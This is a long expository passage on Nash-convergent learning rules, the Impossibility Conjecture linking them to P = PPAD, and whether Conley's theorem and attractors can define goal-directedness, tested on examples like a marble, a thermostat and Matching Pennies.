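The search may need exponentially many moves before it stops, so the argument does not give a fast way to find an equilibrium. It therefore leads to PPAD = CLS but not to the stronger conclusion P = PPAD. The last step also relies on a 2021 proof by John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani that CLS, originally defined differently, is exactly the intersection of PPAD and PLS.

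### The Impossibility Conjecture

These results leave open whether some other locally tractable rule brings players to equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if such a rule exists for every game, then P = PPAD. They call this the *Impossibility Conjecture*, and in the first version of the paper they stated it for nondegenerate games. The converse is easier for those games, because if P = PPAD, a rule can find an equilibrium efficiently and move the players straight to it.

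The main evidence for the conjecture is that economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for such a rule for more than seven decades without finding one. Biggar and colleagues explain why a proof may be hard to find. The arguments about the first two families are *black-box* proofs, which use the moves a hypothetical rule makes at certain states but not how it computes them. To test whether black-box proofs could work in general, Biggar and colleagues introduce a contest between a prover and an adversary.

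The adversary claims to have a Nash-convergent rule for a given game. The prover may ask for the rule's move at a polynomial number of states and must then name an approximate equilibrium. The adversary answers each question with a tiny step of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, in which players shift probability towards strategies that do better than their average. The prover could have computed these steps alone, so the answers don't help. If P ≠ PPAD, the prover fails on some game.

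The adversary still has to show that a Nash-convergent rule could have given the same answers. To construct one, the adversary picks an equilibrium T and lets all states move directly to it, except in tiny balls around the states that the prover asked about. Inside each ball, the rule blends the motion towards T with the answer already given at the centre. This could create a cycle only if T lay extremely close to a line between two states that the prover can compute, and then the prover could have found an approximate equilibrium with the method for lines. The new rule therefore sends every state to T.

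Asking polynomially many questions is therefore not enough to distinguish a rule that always reaches equilibrium from one that can cycle, so a proof of the conjecture would probably have to examine how a rule computes its moves. Biggar and colleagues expect the proof to require new methods that combine complexity theory with topology.

Nobody seems to have proved or disproved the conjecture by early December 2026, and the assumptions behind the three results also remain unproved. If P = NP, then P = PPAD, NP = RP and PPAD = CLS, so proving that any of these pairs differ would settle P versus NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described that problem as unsolved in late November.

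The new results in complexity theory that autumn did not change this. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October brought P versus NP closer to an answer. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a certain logic problem takes exponential time, was disproved later that month. The results on Nash-convergent rules do not rely on that hypothesis.

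### A Lyapunov function that exists and one that can be computed

If a rule's chain recurrent set is exactly the set of Nash equilibria, Conley's theorem guarantees a Lyapunov function L that strictly falls everywhere else. The local-search argument still does not cover every locally tractable rule of this kind, because the search has to compare L at neighbouring grid points and Conley's theorem does not provide an efficient way to calculate L.

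Evaluating Conley's construction at a single state requires knowing the entire future path from that state and the location of every attractor and dual repeller. The Lyapunov function of the straight-line rule is simpler, since it is the squared distance to z, but calculating it still requires knowing z.

In the first version of their paper, Biggar and colleagues separately conjectured that P = PPAD would follow even in this intermediate case, where every nondegenerate game has a locally tractable rule with a Lyapunov function L, but L may be impossible to compute efficiently. Their argument against black-box proofs does not rule out such a proof here, because they could not extend the contest to an adversary who must also report the value of L at each state.

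In a potential game, by contrast, one can calculate Φ from the payoffs and the current profile without knowing where learning will end. Likewise, engineers can evaluate the loss in gradient descent at any setting of the weights. Such a function can measure progress even if the process takes very long to settle.

For a general learning rule, dividing the strategy space into cells gives an approximate Lyapunov function, but the number of cells quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of strategies grows. If two players have ten strategies each and use only probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, there are about 8.5 billion mixed profiles. With twenty strategies each, there are about 400 trillion.

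## Attractors as goals, and the charge that every process then has one

Most authors who link goals to dynamics treat the place where paths end as the goal, or as something close to one. They do not require a function, like a game's potential or a network's loss, that can be calculated without knowing where the process will end.

### Settling as selection

In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), argued that systems in general go to equilibrium and that most of a system's states are not equilibria. A system that settles therefore goes from many states to few. Ashby considered this selection in a purely objective sense, because the system rejects the states it leaves and retains those it stays in. He concluded that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding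 act of selection" (reprinted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *PRINCIPLE OF SELF-ORGANIZATION*).

Ashby wrote here about selection rather than goals. He wanted to refute the common saying that a machine cannot select, and to support the bolder claim that every isolated system with fixed, deterministic laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. He did not think this required any special power of self-organization. According to the notes in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he defined a system's organization as the rule that takes present states into future ones. If the rule seems to change with the state, a different, unchanging rule describes the system better.

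The argument applies even to a machine with finitely many states and a rule picked at random. The rule sends each state to a next one, so every path ends in a cycle, perhaps of length one. If the machine has a million states, on average only about 1,250 of them lie on cycles, and the machine never returns to any of the others once it has left them.

But a rule that never sends two states to the same state eliminates no states, because every state is on a cycle. An hour hand that steps through twelve positions forever is an example. Such rules are rare. With ten states, only about one rule in 2,760 is like this. Ashby's "every machine" is therefore too strong, but selection in his sense is so common that it is no evidence of design or purpose.

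### Targets, basins and self-maintaining networks

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimization for use in thinking about AI. An *optimizing system* has "a tendency to evolve towards one of a set of configurations", the target set, from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction and despite perturbations. Flint wanted a definition that does not divide the world into an agent and the thing the agent works on. A growing tree meets this definition. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree still grows to full size, although it can't be divided into an optimizer and an object being optimized.

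Flint's simplest example is a program that finds √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate with 3 while the program is running, later steps bring it back towards √2, provided the steps are small. This is unusual for a computer program, since overwriting a variable usually does damage or has no effect. But the basin of √2 contains only positive numbers, so if the new value is −3, the program goes to −√2, where the function is also zero.

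The program recovers from being moved to 3 because 3 is in the basin. Robustness therefore adds to the requirement that the target be an attractor only when a perturbation changes the system itself, not just its state. In Flint's example, a ball in a valley no longer rolls to the bottom if someone turns it into a cube. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could push the cube there, or lift the ball over a barrier. Flint counts both systems as optimizing, but the one with the robot more strongly.

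Billiard balls do not qualify. They come to rest, but a small nudge to one of them changes where they all stop. A satellite does not qualify either, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one.

Heylighen, a researcher in cybernetics, interprets a goal as "a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system". He wants to show that goal-directedness is compatible with ordinary causes and needs no vital force, conscious intention or influence from the future. The interpretation is meant to account for several traditional signs of a goal, including *equifinality* (different starting states lead to the same end), persistence despite disturbances, and negative feedback, which counteracts deviations. Heylighen also argues that sufficiently resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions. He takes the resulting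 self-maintaining networks as a model of the first goal-directed systems and of the origin of life.

The words "far-from-equilibrium" are meant to exclude attractors that are natural equilibria, such as a ball at rest at the bottom of a pit. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, write that a goal is instead a state that a system can reach and maintain only by continuing to use energy. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, an entry by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, makes the same distinction. A stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing work, whereas a goal-directed one must intervene to keep a state that would otherwise not last.

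Attractors alone would not be selective enough to identify goals. Busseniers and colleagues accept that any dynamic system eventually ends up in an attractor, which they describe as a region the system can enter but not leave. They illustrate this with three reactions that turn a into b, b into c, and c back into b. Nothing produces a, so it runs out and only b and c remain. If reaching such a region were enough for having a goal, the system's goal would be to get rid of a. In this account, only the additional condition about energy can separate goals from other end states.

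### The marble in a bowl

Philosophers met the same difficulty before Flint and Heylighen wrote. Ernest Nagel and others had defined goal-directed systems by two features of their behaviour. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal along different paths or from different starting points, and *persistent* if it corrects for disturbances along the way.

Bedau objects that a marble in a bowl has both features, yet nobody thinks the marble is trying to reach the bottom. He calls the task of excluding such cases the *equilibrium problem*.

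The marble also has a goal under the goal criterion. Conley's theorem is not needed to show this, because the marble's energy is already a falling function with a physical meaning. A purely mathematical requirement that the function be natural or easy to calculate would therefore not exclude the marble.

One could accept that the marble has a goal, as *Defining optimization* does for attractors in general. Bedau gives two reasons against this. First, equilibria are everywhere, and he quotes Nagel's admission that "the concept of being goal-directed would not be differentiating" if it applied to nearly all processes. Second, a malfunctioning system can settle at a state that isn't its goal. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but its sensor reads 5 degrees too low. It will hold the room at 25 degrees and correct any deviation. If the goal is whatever state the system settles at, the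 thermostat is meeting its goal perfectly, but its owner would say that it is failing to meet a goal of 20.

The second reason is that if a system's goal is wherever it settles, no system that has settled can have missed its goal. This is in some ways a more serious problem than the first, because someone might come to accept that marbles have goals.

Bedau also lists the steady swing of a frictionless pendulum among the problematic equilibria. Whether it belongs there depends on how one describes the state. A nudge changes the size of the swing and nothing restores it, so no particular swing is an attractor. The only thing that persists is that the pendulum swings by some amount.

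### The charge in steps

Nagel's worry was that nearly every process would have a goal. Conley's theorem seems to turn "nearly every" into "every":

1. A process has a goal if some function of its state falls along its paths until the process settles.
2. Every flow on a compact metric space has a complete Lyapunov function, which falls along every path outside the chain recurrent set. Every path approaches that set.
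3. So every such process has a goal.
4. A condition that every process meets cannot separate processes that have goals from those that do not.

The second step is a proved theorem, and the fourth is hard to dispute. If every state of a process is chain recurrent, a complete Lyapunov function never falls, so whether the third step follows depends on what "falls until the process settles" requires in that case.

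On one reading, such a process has settled from the start, so a function that never falls is acceptable. The charge then succeeds and the criterion is empty, but this doesn't depend on Conley's theorem. Every system has a constant function, whether or not its state space is compact, and this function trivially meets the condition. The criterion would also give too many goals to processes that do settle. With a constant function, the marble counts as settled wherever it is, so its goals would include being in some state or other, as well as resting at the bottom.

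On a stricter reading, the function must decrease somewhere, so the third step fails. Bernardi and colleagues point out that if every state is chain recurrent, Conley's theorem provides only a *first integral*, a quantity that stays constant along each path. The frictionless pendulum with limited energy therefore has no goal, and neither do players of Matching Pennies under the replicator dynamic. So the charge that the criterion applies to every process is false.

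However, the test draws the line between processes with goals and those without in an odd place. The circle flow in which every path reaches the same fixed point has no goal under this test, because any continuous function that never rises along its paths is constant. Yet Ashby would say that this flow selects one state from all the others, and it is fully equifinal. Flint's definition is harder to apply, because a nudge forward from the fixed point sends the state all the way round the circle before it returns.

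If one unrolled the circle into an infinite line, the state would also record the number of laps, and the function would not have to return to the same value after a full lap. *Partial section I* (2025) studies Lyapunov functions on spaces unrolled in this way. On the line, the negative of the total angle decreases along every path until the state reaches the next fixed point, so the process passes the test. But unrolling adds a lap counter that the original process may not have.

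The criterion's wording also matters for Conley's square, where every state is chain recurrent but every point that moves loses height. The square has a goal if any continuous function is allowed, but not if the function must be a complete Lyapunov function. Anyone using the theorem to decide which processes have goals has to choose the second version, and must then say that points which all move straight down to a fixed edge are not heading for anything.

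Under this test, adding a single cooling or damped part is enough to give a goal to any process that lacked one. Suppose we treat a cup of hot tea and a frictionless pendulum as one system. Whenever the tea starts out warmer than the room, the difference between their temperatures falls. The combined system therefore passes the test, and its goal is for the tea to be at room temperature while the pendulum swings by any amount.

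These results are less surprising because the theorem classifies individual states. Milionis and colleagues describe it as a deep dichotomy in which each state is either chain recurrent or gradient-like. The criterion instead classifies whole processes by whether they have at least one gradient-like state, so it puts a process that is almost entirely recurrent in the same class as a marble.

People have long made a similar charge against utility functions. As *Defining optimization* notes, any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it did, and 0 to every other history. *Defining optimization* does not consider this a serious threat to definitions of optimization, but holds that a good definition should make clear why. Conley's function has to meet stricter conditions, because it must be continuous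 and depend only on the current state. If a process runs in a loop, a utility function over whole histories still exists, but no function of the state can keep changing in one direction around the loop. A process can therefore fail the strict version of the goal criterion even though it always maximizes some utility function. In both cases, though, someone can construct the function after the fact from what the process does.

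### What the function can explain

That last point is a problem even for processes that pass. In Conley's proof, the function is a sum of terms, one for each attractor, and each term depends on how far the path will still stray from that attractor. So it would be circular to say that the process reaches the attractor because this function falls.

A simpler function, the time left until a process reaches a given state, has the same defect. Under the decay rule dx/dt = −x, the time left until x falls to 0.01 is ln(100x) for any larger starting value, or about 4.6 units from x = 1. This time falls by exactly one unit per unit of time, as it would for any process that is certain to arrive somewhere. The time until a candle goes out falls in the same way, whatever the reason the candle is burning. By contrast, neither the formula for a pendulum's energy nor the rate at which that energy falls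 refers to the place where the pendulum will come to rest.

A defender could fairly reply that a criterion for goals only has to identify them, just as a litmus test identifies acids without explaining acidity. But Heylighen also says that the attractor explains equifinality and persistence. Calling a state an attractor already means that paths from different starting points end there and that small disturbances do not change this. The explanation must come from whatever makes the state attracting, such as a feedback loop in a thermostat or a network of reactions that replaces its own components.

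A complete Lyapunov function also cannot show which of two separate attractors is the main goal, since either can be given the lower value. An author who equates goals with attractors can say that the process has two possible goals and that the starting state determines which one it has.

Reversing time raises a further problem, since it swaps each attractor with its dual repeller. The chain recurrent set stays the same because it depends only on the union of each such pair, as Franks proves for reversible maps.

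For dx/dt = x − x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, the chain recurrent set is {−1, 0, 1}. Every path that does not start at 0 converges to −1 or 1 forwards in time, and every path that does not start at −1 or 1 converges to 0 backwards in time. If the goal is the whole chain recurrent set, the process and its reversal have the same goal, even though almost every path moves away from 0 in the first and towards 0 in the second.

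Ashby's, Flint's and Heylighen's accounts avoid this result because they refer to where paths go and so can leave out repellers. Under the strict criterion, however, a reversible process still has a goal if and only if its reversal has one. If g is a complete Lyapunov function for a flow, then −g is one for the reversed flow, and it falls at the same states where g falls under the original flow.

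### Closed systems and the choice of description

The opposite objection is that attractors are too rare in physics. A closed mechanical system exchanges nothing with its surroundings, and the positions and momenta of all its particles describe its state completely. By Liouville's theorem, the motion preserves volume in the space of these states. If a region of finite volume were a trapping region, the flow would eventually carry it into its own interior, leaving an empty layer just inside the edge. The region's image would then have a smaller volume than the region, which is impossible.

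By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, all states of a closed system are chain recurrent if they have finite total volume. Such a system has no attractor in Conley's sense, other than sets that no path enters from outside, so it has no goal under the strict criterion. If every process in nature is part of one closed system, the criterion seems to imply that nothing has a goal, the opposite of the charge.

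This bears on Flint's definition, which applies to physically closed systems. In one of Flint's examples, builders in a sealed chamber with food, power and materials build a house. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again. An early critic of the definition objected that the target set of a closed system can never be smaller than the basin. This is correct at the level of particles. The starting states that lead to a finished house after a year occupy the same volume as the states they become. The bricks end up in a more special arrangement, but the air is warmer, the food is gone, and the molecules can be in many more arrangements.

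The usual reply for a marble or a pendulum is that it is an open system. A pendulum loses energy through friction to the air and the pivot, which a description by angle and angular velocity leaves out. In that description, friction multiplies the area of every patch of states by e^(−bt/(ml²)) over a time t, where b is the friction coefficient, m the mass and l the length. If b/(ml²) is 0.1 per second, a patch has less than 0.3% of its original area after a minute. Liouville's theorem still holds for the pendulum and its surroundings together. Heylighen's far-from-equilibrium systems are also open, since energy has to keep flowing through them.

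Leaving out details can produce apparent attractors even when nothing enters or leaves the system. For example, we might record only how many of the 100 gas molecules in a sealed box are in the left half. About 96% of the ways to divide the molecules between the halves put 40 to 60 of them on the left. If all 100 start on the left, the count soon drops to about 50 and stays nearby. It can return to 100, but only one arrangement in about 10³⁰ has every molecule on the left, so nobody will see it happen. In practice, the distance from an even split behaves like a Lyapunov function with small fluctuations.

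Conley's theorem does not apply directly to such a count, because the count alone does not determine what comes next, as the state of a flow must. Two arrangements with 70 molecules on the left can lead to different counts a moment later. To apply the theorem, one has to replace the count's actual behavior with an approximate rule, such as an equation for the average count.

The approximation also revives the charge that every process has a goal. Isolated bodies in general drift towards thermal equilibrium and their entropy rises as they do, so minus the entropy is a falling function for all of them. An iron bar that is hot at one end would have an even temperature as its goal. Flint answers that a target has to be small compared with its basin. In the box of gas, the supposed target contains about 96% of the arrangements, so the gas is at most a very weak optimizing system. Flint says much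 the same about the universe as a whole.

But the house passes this test only if we count arrangements of bricks and ignore those of the molecules. Few arrangements of bricks form a house that matches the plan, whereas the full set of particle states that end in a house is as large as the set of states they started from. Both counts are valid, and whether the target is small depends on which one we use.

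The length of time matters too. If the chamber stays sealed, the power eventually runs out, the builders die, and the house decays. The contents eventually approach a uniform mixture of gases, which would then be what the whole process was heading for. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or considering the process only up to a fixed time. *Defining optimization* similarly treats optimization as possibly temporary, because paths in an *ergodic* system eventually spread over the whole state space.

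Under these replies, attractors can still describe ordinary things, but goals then depend on the chosen variables and time span. A pendulum in a sealed room has a goal if its state is just its angle and angular velocity, but it is part of a process with no goal if the state includes the position and momentum of every particle in the room.

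## Further conditions on the criterion, tested on five cases

The marble in a bowl meets the goal criterion, although few people would say it has a goal. Authors who want to keep attractors as evidence of goals have therefore looked for further conditions. This section tests each of six conditions on the same five cases: the marble; a thermostat; the circle flow θ′ = 1 − cos θ, in which every path ends at one fixed point; replicator learning in Matching Pennies; and replicator learning in the drivers' coordination game.

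The thermostat's owner has set it to 20 degrees on a day when it is 5 degrees outside. It turns the heater on when its sensor reads below 19.5 degrees and off when the sensor reads above 20.5. From any starting temperature, the room reaches the band between these two values and then drifts up and down inside it. The distance between the room's temperature and the band falls to zero, so the thermostat meets the goal criterion too.

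### A target much smaller than its basin

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) requires the target to be small relative to the basin of attraction. This answers Daniel Filan's objection that some definitions of optimization would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water molecules inside the bottle, where they have far fewer possible arrangements than they would outside. The cap fails Flint's definition because a molecule placed outside the bottle does not go back in, so the basin and the target are the same set of arrangements.

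To apply the condition, one has to choose a measure of size and a threshold. The thermostat's band is 1 degree wide, a thirtieth of the range from 5 to 35 degrees. Whether that is small enough depends on the threshold chosen.

A more serious problem is that irrelevant variables can enlarge any basin relative to its target. Suppose we add a variable z to a process's description, where z lies between −1 and 1, obeys dz/dt = −z and affects nothing else. Every path then approaches z = 0. If we count values of z within 0.1 of zero as on target, the target takes up a tenth of its former share of the space. With six such variables, the share shrinks by a factor of a million. Even the players of Matching Pennies, whose only target is the whole square, would then have a target that takes up a millionth of the space.

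Banning variables that affect nothing else does not remove the problem. If a program keeps resetting a stored 8-bit number to zero, its target is one value in 256. With a 64-bit number, the target is one value in about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, although the program does nothing more impressive.

### Recovery from disturbances

The second condition requires Nagel's two signs of a goal, which are reaching it by different routes (plasticity) and correcting for disturbances (persistence). Any attractor with a basin larger than itself meets this condition, including the bottom of the marble's bowl. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by also requiring the variables governing the system to be independent of one another. Bedau examines six ways to make this requirement more precise and rejects them all.

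His test case for a real goal is the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, so the criterion could require two independent restoring forces. A pendulum with a steel bob that swings above a magnet would also meet this condition, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the two forces to coordinate excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately.

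Nagel later proposed that the system's own structure must produce the balance between disturbance and response. A governor, for example, regulates the speed of a steam engine only while it is connected to the engine. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl also stops returning to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl. Requiring a complicated causal connection doesn't help either, because a very complicated system can still have no goal. As an example, he imagines a pendulum hanging from the bob of another, with a string whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

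The condition can also exclude too much, because a system can have a goal that it never reaches. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. It is not enough to say that the cat's goal is a mouse because it would have caught one if one had appeared. If its owner would have offered it salmon at that moment, the cat would have ignored the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. It would also have gone after a bowl of cream, although that was not why it was crouching there. Adding "unless some obstacle intervenes" makes the definition trivial if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome.

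Philosophers have had the same trouble defining fragility by what would happen if someone struck an object. Many now treat such dispositions as real properties that cannot be reduced to a list of hypothetical outcomes, and Tugby explores the same view of goal-directedness. An attractor account cannot easily avoid the difficulty, because although a flow specifies what would happen from every state, whether the cat's paths lead to the mouse depends on whether the state includes the owner and the salmon.

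### Energy to stay in place

The third condition is Heylighen's requirement that the system keep using energy to stay at the attractor. This excludes the marble, but it also excludes systems in which energy plays no role. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) raises this objection using Lenia, a simulated world in which patterns move about and keep their shape. Lenia satisfies many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness but has no obvious energy variable. Learning in games, where the state consists of probabilities, has no obvious energy variable either. The paper suggests classifying systems by the complexity of their attractor landscapes instead, which would put the ball in a bowl and Lenia's creatures on one scale. Bedau's elaborate pendulum is a reason not to rely on complexity alone.

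The energy-flow condition also admits things without goals. The whirlpool in a draining bath lasts only while water keeps flowing through it, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the whirlpool in the way that water is good for a plant. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, list vortices and convection cells among the simple structures that depend on a flow of energy. For behaviour to be goal-directed, they also require an action to begin in relation to a goal, adapt to disturbances along the way, and end or continue depending on whether the goal has been reached. They still describe goals as attractors, but as temporary ones that organise an animal's movements and perceptions.

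Other recent work also requires the system to maintain itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes goal-directedness as the tendency of an autonomous organisation to preserve or restore the conditions it needs to survive, and distinguishes this from a target that a designer assigns to a machine. In *Bridging the Gap* (2025), goals arise when systems far from equilibrium acquire information about their surroundings and use it to keep themselves viable. A thermostat fails these stricter tests because it does nothing to preserve its own parts, although it passes Heylighen's original condition whenever the heater has to work.

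### A function specified in advance

The fourth condition is that someone can write down the function and calculate it at any state without first working out the paths. A network's loss and a game's potential meet this condition, but the function constructed in Conley's proof does not.

A similar requirement would help with inferring goals from behaviour. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that an all-zero reward function is consistent with any behaviour, just as a constant function never rises along any path. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be interpreted as having that output as its goal. They conclude that an observer needs a further principle to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

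The fourth condition does not exclude the marble, whose energy qualifies, but it makes some errors detectable. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads 5 degrees too low. Someone who wrote down the distance from 20 degrees in advance can see it fall to zero and then rise again as a cold room warms to about 25. The criterion then implies that 20 degrees is not the thermostat's goal, although its owner would disagree. An engineer who knew about the faulty sensor could have written down the distance from 25 degrees instead, so the verdict depends partly on who writes the distance down.

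### A goal stored in the system

If a system stores its goal, changing the stored goal should change its behavior. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place. Generally, no microscopic change will make a ball in a valley roll somewhere else. A tree is an intermediate case, since giving its leaves a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

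*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a related test that psychologists use on animals. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If a rat with little training stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps going there, its behaviour may be mere habit. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about goals.

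Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally contain representations of their goals. Even where something is stored, its content can be unclear. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking inside a system, like observing its behaviour, does not settle whether it has one goal or another specified in finer detail. The thermostat's dial, for example, could store the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees or the goal of keeping the sensor's reading at 20. The two normally lead to the same behaviour. If someone holds a candle to the sensor, the heater stays off and the room gets cold, which counts against the room-temperature goal. But the test leaves open any number of more detailed goals that differ only in situations nobody has tried.

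### A goal that improves prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so is a useful way to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour: as a *device*, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which pursues a goal. If D is the probability that a weighted average of devices gives to the observed behaviour, and A is the corresponding probability for agents, then

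P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

provided the observer considers both explanations equally likely at the start.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Its path can be explained as that of a device, which chooses each move from its last move and what is directly in front of it, or as that of an agent, which has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a best step towards it. Both explanations allow for occasional deviations. The table gives −ln D and −ln A for five paths. A lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

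| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path is over 900 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, and running in circles is over 250 million times as likely under the device explanation. The inefficient path still counts as an agent's because so few paths reach that balloon.

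The result depends on which explanations the observer allows. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards another before it arrives. It scores 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a fixed goal, but only 30.3 as an agent that may change its goal. Two observers can therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same moves. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

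They also note a problem with measuring simplicity by program length. A device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner. They suggest also counting computing time, which heavily penalizes device programs that contain a planner.

A system can pass this test without containing anything that looks like a stored goal. One of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo chooses strong moves without searching ahead. Its mechanism is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful description of its behavior.

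Another safeguard is to penalise trivial goals, as Adam Shimi has suggested in work on AI alignment. The goal of being in any state at all fits every system perfectly, so a good fit should count for less when the goal is that easy to meet. Shimi concedes that this does not settle the choice between two equally trivial goals that fit equally well.

### How the five cases fare

The last two columns of the table treat the two players and their learning rule as one process.

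| Condition | Marble | Thermostat | Circle flow | Matching Pennies | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small target | yes | yes | disputed | no | yes |
| Recovery | yes | yes | disputed | no | yes |
| Energy to stay in place | no | in cold weather | disputed | does not apply | does not apply |
| Function specified in advance | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Stored goal | no | yes | no | no | disputed |
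| Better prediction | no | tie | no | no | disputed |

The thermostat does best, but its results are less secure than they look. When it is 20 degrees outside, the room stays at 20 without heating, so the thermostat fails the energy condition even though its setting hasn't changed. Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge" in their test, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

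For the marble, the prediction row follows their remark about a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Similarly, saying that the marble wants to reach the bottom does not explain why it rolls past it and back.

Bedau doubts that any condition on a system's dynamics could settle the marble's case. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl. The object moves exactly as the marble does, but it is part of a goal-directed system, and Bedau thinks this is at least partly because its behaviour benefits the creature. None of the six conditions requires a benefit. However, it is doubtful that every goal benefits someone. Tugby cites an example from the early cyberneticists Rosenblueth and Wiener of a weapon that turns out to be organised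 to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. The weapon would have a goal by their standards, but it is hard to see whom its behaviour would benefit.

All paths of the circle flow end at a single point, the smallest possible target, but by Conley's definition the smallest attractor is the whole circle. Whether the state recovers from a nudge is also disputed, because a nudge past the fixed point sends it all the way round the circle before it returns. Regular small nudges forward would keep the state going round, whereas a marble under regular small nudges stays near the bottom of the bowl.

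Machines that obey the same equation can differ in their energy use. Consider a pendulum in thick oil, under a constant twisting force just strong enough to hold it horizontal. A weight on a cord can hold it there without using energy, whereas an electric motor draws current even while nothing moves. The equation alone therefore doesn't determine whether the system passes the energy condition.

In the drivers' game, each driver's payoff equals the potential Φ, so a driver who calculates that payoff also calculates the function that rises as the pair learns. If each driver also receives 3 whenever the *other* keeps right, their incentives stay the same, because neither can affect their own bonus, and they learn along exactly the same paths. But Φ is no longer either driver's payoff, and neither needs to calculate it. So whether the pair stores its goal depends on details that don't affect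 its behaviour.

The prediction test is also inconclusive for the drivers. "They will end up on the same side" is short and true from almost every starting state. The two replicator equations are not much longer, and they also predict which side.

Applying the six conditions doesn't require Conley's theorem. Target size and recovery require only attractors and basins, which are defined without reference to a function. Whether a system uses energy is a question for physics, and intervening on the system shows whether it stores a goal. The prediction test compares probabilities. The remaining condition does concern a function, but it excludes the one from Conley's proof, and anyone who has written down a suitable function can check directly whether it falls. At most, the theorem can save them the search for such a function by showing when every complete Lyapunov function is constant.

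### The pair and its players

Matching Pennies fails every condition that applies to it, although each player clearly aims to win pennies. The result in the table is for the two players treated as one system, and it changes if we treat a single player as the system.

Suppose the first player learns by the replicator dynamic against an opponent who shows heads with probability 0.8 in every round. The first player's probability of heads rises towards 1, and their expected winnings rise towards 0.6 pennies per round. This process has a small target and recovers from disturbances. It also has a falling function, the negative of the expected winnings, that anyone can write down in advance. If the opponent switches to showing heads with probability 0.2, the target changes to tails. The player's aim is therefore easier to describe by the winnings than by any particular state.

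When both players learn, the first player's expected winnings are (2x − 1)(2y − 1), where x and y are the two probabilities of heads. They change at the rate

4x(1 − x)(2y − 1)² − 4y(1 − y)(2x − 1)².

The first term comes from the first player's own adjustments and is never negative, while the second comes from the opponent's adjustments and is never positive. Neither player's adjustments lower their own winnings or raise the other's, and the two effects cancel over a full lap. In any game, the part of a replicator learner's change in payoff due to their own adjustments equals the variance of their strategies' payoffs, so it cannot be negative. Whether the players' adjustments add up to a common descent depends on the game.

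Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what one defines as the agent. She compares observers to tailors because they design agents by deciding where the system ends. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, also makes the relationship between parts and wholes central to a minimal notion of agency. Abel and colleagues treat the boundary as one of several arbitrary choices that an observer must make before asking whether something is an agent.

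In Matching Pennies, however, the answers are not arbitrary once the boundary is fixed. Mathematically, no function falls along the pair's loops, and each player's adjustments never lower that player's own winnings. It can therefore be true both that the players have goals and that the pair has none.

A joint process can also have a target that none of its participants wants. In the drivers' game with the bonuses, each driver gets 4 if both keep right and 1 if both keep left. If each starts by keeping left with probability 0.6, each gains by keeping left more often, so Φ rises steadily until both always keep left. Each driver's expected payoff falls steadily from 1.72 to 1, because keeping left more often reduces the other driver's expected bonus.
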